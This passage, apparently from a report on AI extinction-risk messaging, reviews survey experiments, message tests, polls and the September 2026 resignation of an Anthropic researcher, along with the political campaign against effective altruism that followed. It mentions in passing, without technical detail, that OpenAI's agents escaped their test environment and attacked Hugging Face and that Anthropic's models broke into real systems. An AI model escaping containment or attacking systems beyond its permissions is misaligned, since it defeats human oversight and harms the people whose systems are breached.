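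Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures. *Capability* was how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it, *likelihood* was the chance of it happening within ten years, and *impact* was how significant it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi began with capability alone. They added likelihood and impact in the second study after realising that the original question might mix the two, since someone can think extinction very unlikely but still consider it the worst possible outcome.

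In the third study, which used all three measures, people rated present harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two about equally on impact. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The coefficient β is the average change in points on the scale, and P is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so with the usual P threshold of 0.05 they could expect three or four false positives even if no headline had an effect. The adjusted P corrects for this.

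| What people rated | Study | Scale | β | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
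| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. All but one of the figures for present harms are positive, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts negative ones, though most are too small to distinguish from chance. In the first study, people who had read only about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing present harms.

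The exception is the 0.42-point drop in the perceived impact of present harms in the second study. Its adjusted P of 0.051 narrowly misses the threshold, which alone is not a reason to dismiss it. The third study gives a better reason for doubt. It had more participants, and each rated every statement, whereas those in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement from each category. The third study found a rise of 0.11 points. Its P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. That range includes a slight distraction effect, but not one as large as in the second study. Half of the participants in the second study were British and all of those in the third were American, so a difference between the countries could also explain the different results.

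The paper's title states flatly that existential risk narratives "do not distract". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The caution is sensible, because reading five headlines once is very different from hearing about extinction every week for a year. Rating scales also let people report high concern about every danger, since rating one highly doesn't require rating another lower.

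Legislators, editors and funders have to choose between risks even when they worry about both equally, because their time, space and money are limited. A senator with time for only one hearing must choose between extinction and biased hiring software, and a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. Buolamwini's fear was about these decision-makers, so surveys of the public cannot test it.

### Attention and money after the letters

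Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction, looked for signs of distraction from present harms in the months after the 2023 letters. The main American policy of that period was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". The Bletchley summit fits the distraction hypothesis better, since three of its four sessions on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said this was because other international bodies and national governments were already handling present harms.

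Groups that work on present harms also kept receiving money. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

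Grunewald also used Google search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, including copyright, algorithmic bias and the names of well-known critics. Ten showed no clear effect. Searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell a little when interest in existential risk rose, while searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League increased.

None of this is strong evidence, as Grunewald admits. ChatGPT had made people curious about AI in general, so interest in present harms could have grown even if talk of extinction drew some attention away from them, and the grants might have been larger still without that talk. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the more dramatic predictions of 2023 that extinction would take over the debate.

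Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's paper by saying that he had been wrong about the distraction hypothesis and had reached this view more than a year earlier. He thinks the hypothesis has failed for policy as well as for public opinion, because the two camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, even though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

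Britain's AI Security Institute dropped its focus on bias in 2025, which makes it a possible counterexample, although the government justified the change by citing security rather than extinction risk.

### What people believe after a warning

Warnings of extinction change what people think, at least for a while. *Paper summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an early test on 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten groups of 50. After they saw a media item about the danger, their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. A related post, *AI x-risk in the news*, compared outlets. Items from *The Economist* and CNN raised concern by 1.5 points on average, compared with 0.9 for a Fox News article and 0.7 for a Fox News video.

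Both tests questioned the same people before and after, so they have the same weaknesses as the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares. Hoes and Gilardi's quarter-point result is more trustworthy because they used a control group.

The emotional tone of a warning also affects how people respond. In an experiment on 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about existential risk did most to raise people's sense of danger and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Hopeful messages did more to raise support for regulation in general, because they also persuaded people that regulation could work. Campaigners who want regulation may therefore do better with a less frightening message.

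Optimistic messages about AI can reduce support for regulating it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either good or bad news about AI's effects on the environment. The good news made people more hopeful, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Companies that advertise AI's benefits can therefore weaken support for regulation even if they don't mention it.

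Few of these experiments followed people for long. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes one that checked back after several days. Participants worked under an "algorithmic boss" and then read expert comments on how AI might affect society. When researchers asked them days later, their opinions about governments' use of AI had shifted significantly. The comments dealt with matters such as accuracy and racial bias, so the effect of a warning about extinction might not last as long.

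### Choosing the best and worst of four messages

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

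The study used best-worst scaling, also called maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw a random four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. This forced them to choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time often give high marks to nearly all of them.

Each person saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, counting repeats, so the whole sample saw 1,063 × 60 = 63,780, or about 3,540 showings for each of the 18 messages. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people chose it as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of showings. If everyone chose at random, each message would be best in a quarter of its showings and worst in another quarter, so it would score zero. The other figures in this table are invented.

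| Message | Showings | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular one | 3,540 | 1,300 | 600 | +0.20 |
| An average one | 3,540 | 885 | 885 | 0 |
| An unpopular one | 3,540 | 600 | 1,200 | −0.17 |

The scores must average zero, because every set produces one best and one worst. A message with a negative score may therefore still be quite persuasive, but less so than the messages it was compared with.

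Of the six message themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

The result for mental health shows how much can depend on a single sentence. One of the three messages on that theme, a short story about an AI therapist that had made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Existential risk also had only three messages, and other writers might have written better ones. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested very few of the possible messages.

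The Seismic Foundation and its partners, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, were also testing their own advice. They want to persuade the public to demand AI regulation, and before presenting the data, the paper argues at length against leading with extinction. This does not make the data wrong. All six themes could have come from the same campaign, and a team that fears catastrophe had no obvious reason to want the catastrophe theme to come last.

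Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and engage less with things unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects. The first is the least convincing, because their own best example of a story that did rouse the public is the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, which people who avoid all thought of death would also have avoided. The third reason fits this example better, since any parent can imagine such a loss. It would also explain why weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic but familiar danger, did better than existential risk.

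### From preference to action

People can misjudge which messages would move them to act. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports on a trial in which people said that gentle, polite messages about the climate would motivate them. But when the researchers tested different advertisements on 350,000 Facebook users, urgent ones that gave instructions did better. A best-worst test relies on the same kind of judgement, so its results could be wrong in the same way.

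*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that how much a conversation with an AI model changed people's attitudes did not predict how much it changed their behaviour. Participants talked with the model for two to ten turns and then had the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address.

Average preferences can also mislead a campaign, which may need only a few determined people. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 readers like message A best, and five of them write to their representative. Only 100 like message B best, but 30 of them write. Message A would win a best-worst test by a wide margin, even though message B prompted six times as many people to write. Trippenbach and colleagues found a hint of this problem in their focus groups. People cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected them with politics and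 often thought it was up to themselves to retrain.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a trial that came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur who is new to AI safety, describes the results. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

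This is the best evidence so far that extinction is a weak call to action, because it comes from a randomised experiment rather than people's guesses about themselves. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people acted, and the share who signed is for all the groups combined, so it doesn't show which text won the most signatures. The post is also partisan and needs to be read with some care. It cites the Seismic Foundation for a fall in concern about loss of control from 67% to 36% in two years, but the foundation's own paper describes that concern as steady at around 60%.

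Social Change Lab has a stake in the subject as well. Its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised campaigners and their funders evidence they could use immediately, and offered to advise at least two advocacy groups. Its recent donors included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Climate Emergency Fund. Readers who distrust research paid for by donors worried about AI might have the same concern about a climate funder supporting a group whose trial put environmental harm first. But general support is weak evidence of bias in either case, and the group had registered its plan in advance.

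The American and British results match on extinction but cannot be used to confirm each other on much else. Trippenbach and colleagues tested no message about the environment, and the British index had no separate entry for children. Jobs ranked first in one test and well below first in the other.

The LessWrong post also compares campaigns outside the laboratory. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But marching takes far more effort than signing, and the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence has many more signatures than the petition. The post also mentions that ControlAI, with three full-time staff, has used the extinction message to persuade more than 100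 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures, so a message that does badly with the average adult may still work on a small, powerful audience.

### A warning with an example

Both tests came before the events of autumn 2026, the Seismic one by almost a year. How people respond to talk of extinction may depend on what has been in the news. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, one before and one after such a change in the news. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show how much they like what they are hearing. Engagious held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

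The first-round script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then presented warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe too. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the writers replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risk no longer sounded like scaremongering to them.

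The conservatives' reaction suggests a weakness in the 2023 statement's reliance on famous signatories. People who distrust technology executives are unlikely to believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. An argument based on an incident does not require the audience to trust the speaker, at least once the facts are established.

The comparison is limited because Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, the groups were small, and the writers changed other things at the same time. They replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe of themselves, with one that it is dehumanising, and they acknowledged that the danger sounds like Hollywood. They also tested an optimistic script for the other side and judged its arguments weak, but people who want more regulation may not write the best case against it. A randomised trial that varied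 only the Hugging Face passage would be cheap, and would show whether a real example makes people respond better to a message that otherwise ranks last.

Participants in the first round supported all six rules that Engagious asked them about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The rules included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch" and tighter controls on chip exports. Conservatives liked these specific rules much better than the idea of "more regulation".

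### Campaigning on jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with jobs and children, hoping to produce what they call a spillover. For example, anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that politicians might stop at parental controls.

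The LessWrong post offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The campaign for that law owed much to the death of Molly Russell, which a coroner attributed partly to harmful material online. The law now covers far more than the material she saw, and ministers keep extending it, but every extension has concerned what people encounter online. A law that began with chatbots and children would have to be extended much further to cover superintelligence, and the post calls this the least proven part of its argument.

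The strategy need not be dishonest, though some people will think it is. A doctor who mainly fears lung cancer may tell a teenager that smoking ruins the skin, because this is true, the teenager cares about it, and quitting solves both problems. In the same way, a campaigner who fears extinction can talk about chatbots and children if the harm is real and the proposed law would reduce it. Compulsory testing meets that standard, since testers can check both how a model treats a suicidal teenager and whether it helps make a weapon. A worldwide halt to training larger models would not, because it would do little about the chatbots children already use, and a parent who signed a petition about those chatbots has not asked for a halt.

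Allies also deserve to know what they are joining. According to the LessWrong post, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones," meaning that opponents of data centres can help the cause without sharing its beliefs. Coalitions often work like that, but people fighting over their water bills might object to being called useful, particularly if the campaign drops the water issue once it gets the law it wants on advanced AI.

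Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did when it explained why its news service covers jobs and privacy. Few people who see an advertisement about children will read a preprint, so campaigners need to be candid in the campaign itself. Engagious's second script did this by moving from present harms to catastrophe within a few minutes. If people support the same six rules whether or not they fear catastrophe, a group that wants those rules probably loses little by admitting which danger worries it most.

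## The September 2026 resignation and the campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 a researcher's resignation brought the warning about extinction to an enormous audience. Within a week the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name, and soon each side accused the other of running an organised campaign.

### Seven posts

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was leaving the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

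Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the overnight audience at more than 100 million people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported over 110 million views for the first post that week. The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million by 13 September. One person can account for several views on X, so the number of people who saw the post is lower than its view count.

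According to Stanciuc's summary, Coxon argued that the companies' safety research is too weak for the pressure it is under, though he did not call it fake, and that people who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone. In his sixth post, he suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

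Most of the audience probably missed the suggestion of a ban in Coxon's sixth post. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the third post, which had 24.1 million views when the first had more than 100 million. In Entman's terms, the first post supplied a problem, a cause and a moral judgement, but the remedy came five posts later. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not said what anyone was supposed to do. That is unfair given the sixth post, but governments would have to impose a ban, and an ordinary reader had little to act on.

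Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. By paddo's count, Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. Coxon's resignation was different, paddo argues, because senior people still at the companies publicly agreed with the warning. By the next morning, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence aligned with human values and was not clearly on track to find one.

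Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution". Five days after the resignation, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, though he proposed pacing development rather than banning it. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety had hoped to create this kind of "common knowledge".

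The replies cannot be the whole explanation. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and about a week later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems. Readers of Coxon's posts therefore had recent examples in mind, unlike readers of Leike's.

### How "10%" sounds inside and outside a laboratory

Hubinger's 10% estimate alarmed people more than Coxon's adjectives did. AI researchers often share such estimates, a habit Axios describes as a dialect that sounds foreign to most people. Within a lab, "10%" can mean that a researcher is deeply uncertain about an unprecedented technology.

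A hypothetical researcher might arrive at such a figure by guessing that there is a 20% chance that existing safety methods will fail on a superintelligence, and a 50% chance that such a failure would kill everyone. Multiplying the two gives 10%. A colleague who guessed 2% for the first chance would get 1%, and the two would still consider each other reasonable.

Most percentages that people see outside the laboratory come from counting. Airlines count crashes, and drug companies count the patients in a trial who had a bad reaction. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that the company does not know how to make it safe. Price's crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species is one in ten million, a million times lower than Hubinger's one in ten.

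Lay readers were not making a mistake, though. An estimate based on guesswork deserves less trust than one based on counting, but it could as easily be too low as too high. A passenger told that nobody knew the risk of a crash, but that the safety chief's best guess was one in ten, would still leave the plane. Some researchers call the figure mere shorthand for uncertainty, which explains where it came from but gives nobody a reason to be calm.

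The probabilities that circulated that week were also for different events. Hubinger's was for the death of all humans within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% is for extinction, while Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which might leave most people alive. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, wondered what outcome could be as bad as extinction.

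Benthall prefers a formula for risk, R = H × E × V. H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. Warnings of extinction make E enormous, because it covers everyone alive and perhaps everyone who would have lived later, but they often name the hazard only as "AI". The formula is easier to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the hazard is a group of agents that break into computers, and a hospital can test how vulnerable its own computers are.

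The warning also changed as people repeated it. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026), a physicist's essay on science communication, objects to retellings that turn this possibility into a date. Predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting that someone will also deploy them, that safeguards will fail and that everybody will die by then. Even paddo, a sympathetic writer, changed a timeframe. Hubinger gave his odds for the "next decade", which runs to 2036, but paddo summarized them as odds for "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

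### The suspicion of marketing

Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that Axios thought might reach $2 trillion, so many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible mistake by the company or deliberate fear marketing. Benthall noted that the public was hearing about extinction again just as AI companies prepared to sell shares, but added that the worry had motivated many of their founders from the start. Coxon had anticipated the accusation of marketing and wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt".

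The suspicion rests mainly on timing, which is weak evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been preparing share offerings for some time, so almost any warning that autumn would have come shortly before one. Coxon left before his first Anthropic shares vested, so he had less to gain from a high share price than if he had stayed. Anthropic's official response was a bland sentence about having some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

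Hubinger's admission is the hardest part to explain as advertising. Anthropic presents itself to customers as the careful supplier, and its head of alignment science had just told them that the company had no plan for its central problem. Anthropic could have boasted about its product's power without admitting this, although an investor could still interpret the admission as such a boast.

### The suspicion of an organised operation

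Ben Goertzel, who founded the AGI project SingularityNET and so wants the technology built, made the other accusation. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon was a believer who joined the industry and chose when to leave it with help from an experienced network, rather than a programmer frightened by the work.

Goertzel points to Coxon's life before he worked on frontier models. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. That figure comes from the Capital Research Center, the conservative watchdog behind InfluenceWatch. Goertzel calls it "online gossip at this point", because the records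 that would confirm the figure no longer seem to be public. He also cites 80,000 Hours' past advice to join AI companies and change them from within, and Coxon's remark to *Time* that he hopes to keep explaining the coming years of AI to the public.

Other sceptics pointed to the timing. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy had shared the post within 15 minutes. In paddo's view this was an ordinary press embargo, in which a reporter gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. An embargo shows that Coxon planned his exit with a newspaper, but it doesn't show that a movement planned it for him.

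If the scholarship is real, Coxon's alarm is weaker evidence of what is happening inside AI laboratories, because someone who accepted money in 2022 to work on the long-term future was probably worried about AI before he joined one. He had also spent little time at Anthropic. According to the Daily Caller he arrived in July, which allows ten weeks at most, and other accounts range from six weeks to four months. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised at "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job", in a post reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026).

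As paddo says, the colleagues who backed Coxon make up for his short stay, though they are less independent than they look. Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he joined Anthropic, so he too already had the fear when he arrived. But he has watched Anthropic's alignment work for years. When he says the company has no adequate plan, he is reporting on his own department, and the views he brought from outside would not make that report false.

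By late October, the accusation had expanded to cover events from the whole summer. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the conservative student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, describes a "premeditated effort" that used the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and the July letter in which more than 1,000 AI company employees asked for help in pacing development. Wang links two nonprofits that had supported the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, to effective altruism through their donors and their leaders' careers.

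Some of these ties are solid. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and spoke at its San Francisco conference in 2016. Other ties are remote, such as Wang's point that Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley later worked as a director. Hedley was there in 2024 and 2025, after the fund had collapsed with FTX in 2022.

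Wang also considers it significant that two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and that Anthropic ranks first or second among their campaign contributors. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such rankings add up money from employees and political committees. The donations are fair to report, but OpenAI and Hugging Face chose the date of the disclosure, and legislators can respond quickly to a real incident without secret instructions. The nonprofits that signed the letter were clearly trying to use these events, but proving that effective altruists arranged Coxon's resignation would require evidence such as a message or payment concerning the resignation itself, not a scholarship from four years earlier.

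### The administration's campaign

The first political reactions did not follow party lines. Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's thread "scary as hell". Then the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and the White House pushed back.

On 14 September, Donald Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". An account at the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) collects these attacks and David Sacks's talk of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". By 17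 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) had described a series of official posts that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

A memo then circulated inside the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for Axios and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. By November the news agency AFP was calling it "a White House memo", which makes it sound more official than it was.

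The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". "Shrimp" refers to the movement's interest in animal welfare, and "future hypothetical people" refers to longtermism. The memo names Dario Amodei as one of the network's builders, along with his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety. It also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without linking any of them to Amodei.

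The memo's portrait is partly accurate. *Time* had found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Both Amodeis deny belonging to the movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Anthropic may be playing down a connection that has become embarrassing, but the memo's description of Amodei as a founder of the movement goes well beyond the early ties *Time* found.

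None of this bears on whether AI is dangerous, since someone can believe that shrimp matter morally and still be right about AI. The campaign moved the argument from the risk to the people who warn of it, and voters with no opinion about machine learning may well have one about veganism. Effective altruists are a convenient target for such a campaign. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of them leaned left, about 69% were men and 75% were white, with an average age of 32.

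Administration officials also made a policy argument, that slower development would let China catch up. According to Nolan and Forlini, officials feared a fall in the stock market too, which AI shares had lifted. Someone could accept the argument about China, still take the danger seriously, and ask for a slowdown that includes China, but calling the danger a hoax ruled out that position.

Like Trump's allies, a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company criticized the movement, telling Curi and Caputo that its beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". Both the donor and the administration stand to lose from tighter AI rules.

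### The movement's answers

Effective altruists were slow to respond, partly because nobody speaks for them. By the time Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, spoke to AFP, the *New York Post* had called the movement a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". In the AFP report, which eNCA carried in November, Hoeijmakers said it was good that the movement has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

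Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism conceded that its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misunderstand them, and that it could explain them better. He saw the attacks as an opportunity because people had become curious. A participant at the movement's New York conference in October responded to its portrayal as a disciplined cult by saying that effective altruists share values but not an identity.

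These answers defend the movement's character but do not address the charge that groups with the same donors promote the same message. One supporter came close to conceding it. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who was at first put off by the movement's interest in AI, told AFP that without its pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today. Sacks would agree that the movement had this influence, but he would not welcome it.

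### An analysis of 10,000 posts

Tyler Johnston turned the accusation of a paid campaign back on those making it. He is a party to the dispute because he founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and has been subpoenaed by OpenAI. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September, Johnston (2026) asks whether the attacks were honest scepticism about well-funded charities or an industry campaign.

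He used AI tools and targeted keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that the evaluator METR is untrustworthy, and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time, but each became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay on slowing down.

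Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the industry or the White House. They include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He concludes that the accusation of a concerted messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

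He acknowledges that he looked mainly at X and that some of the commentators have only uncertain links to the industry. Some of the busiest, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, have no known links. He also notes that a few critics are on the left and dismiss fears about safety as industry hype. He accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk, and that they deserve scepticism too.

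The search also covered only hostile phrases, so it can show that industry accounts pushed the message hard but not what share of all the criticism came from them. The sudden rise in hostile posts is poor evidence of an industry plot, just as three quick reposts are poor evidence of an effective altruist one. Thousands of people posted about Coxon that week because he was in the news, and the same search run on the other side's slogans would have found a peak on the same days.

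The funding of some of the accounts is better evidence, because it gives them a known interest. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), an article in the donor-funded newsletter Transformer, lists Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as early backers of the political fund. Brockman's backing complicates Johnston's picture of a single industry, since OpenAI's chief executive had just endorsed pacing. The clearest case of coordination, which keyword counts cannot establish, remains the earlier Instagram campaign by Build American AI, because reporters found influencers whom it was paying.

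### What the polls can show

Pollsters questioned Americans repeatedly that autumn, and journalists often read the results as a sudden wave of fear. The questions varied a great deal.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, mid-September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
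| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 53% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The ten-point gap between Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% two weeks later does not establish a rise in concern, because the polls used different wording. Quinnipiac's figure covers people who were somewhat concerned that something could potentially happen, while Politico's covers people who saw a moderate risk of it. The first is a weaker statement, so more people will agree with it. Headlines also added emphasis. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported the Politico result, although a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

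Two questions allow a comparison over time. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that its figure for harm in daily life has changed little since March, so opinion hardly moved through the Hugging Face attack, the resignation and the administration's campaign. But the question is about everyday harm, so fear of extinction could have risen without affecting the figure.

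The other comparison is about extinction but covers three years. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Concern grew only among liberals, and the increase could have come at any time in those years. There is no sign here that three years of warnings won conservatives over, which fits their cool response to famous executives in Engagious's first focus groups.

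Nolan and Forlini cited the Politico poll to suggest that hostility to AI had grown since the administration began its attacks. One poll cannot show growth, and the dates do not support the claim either. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the result on 16 September, two days after the post about Americanism, which left almost no time for a backlash to form and for pollsters to measure it.

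A pollster would have needed to ask the same question three times to separate Coxon's effect from the administration's: before 8 September, in the six days before the official attacks began, and after they began. Without those polls, a rise in the belief that AI could destroy humanity cannot be attributed to either the post or the attacks.

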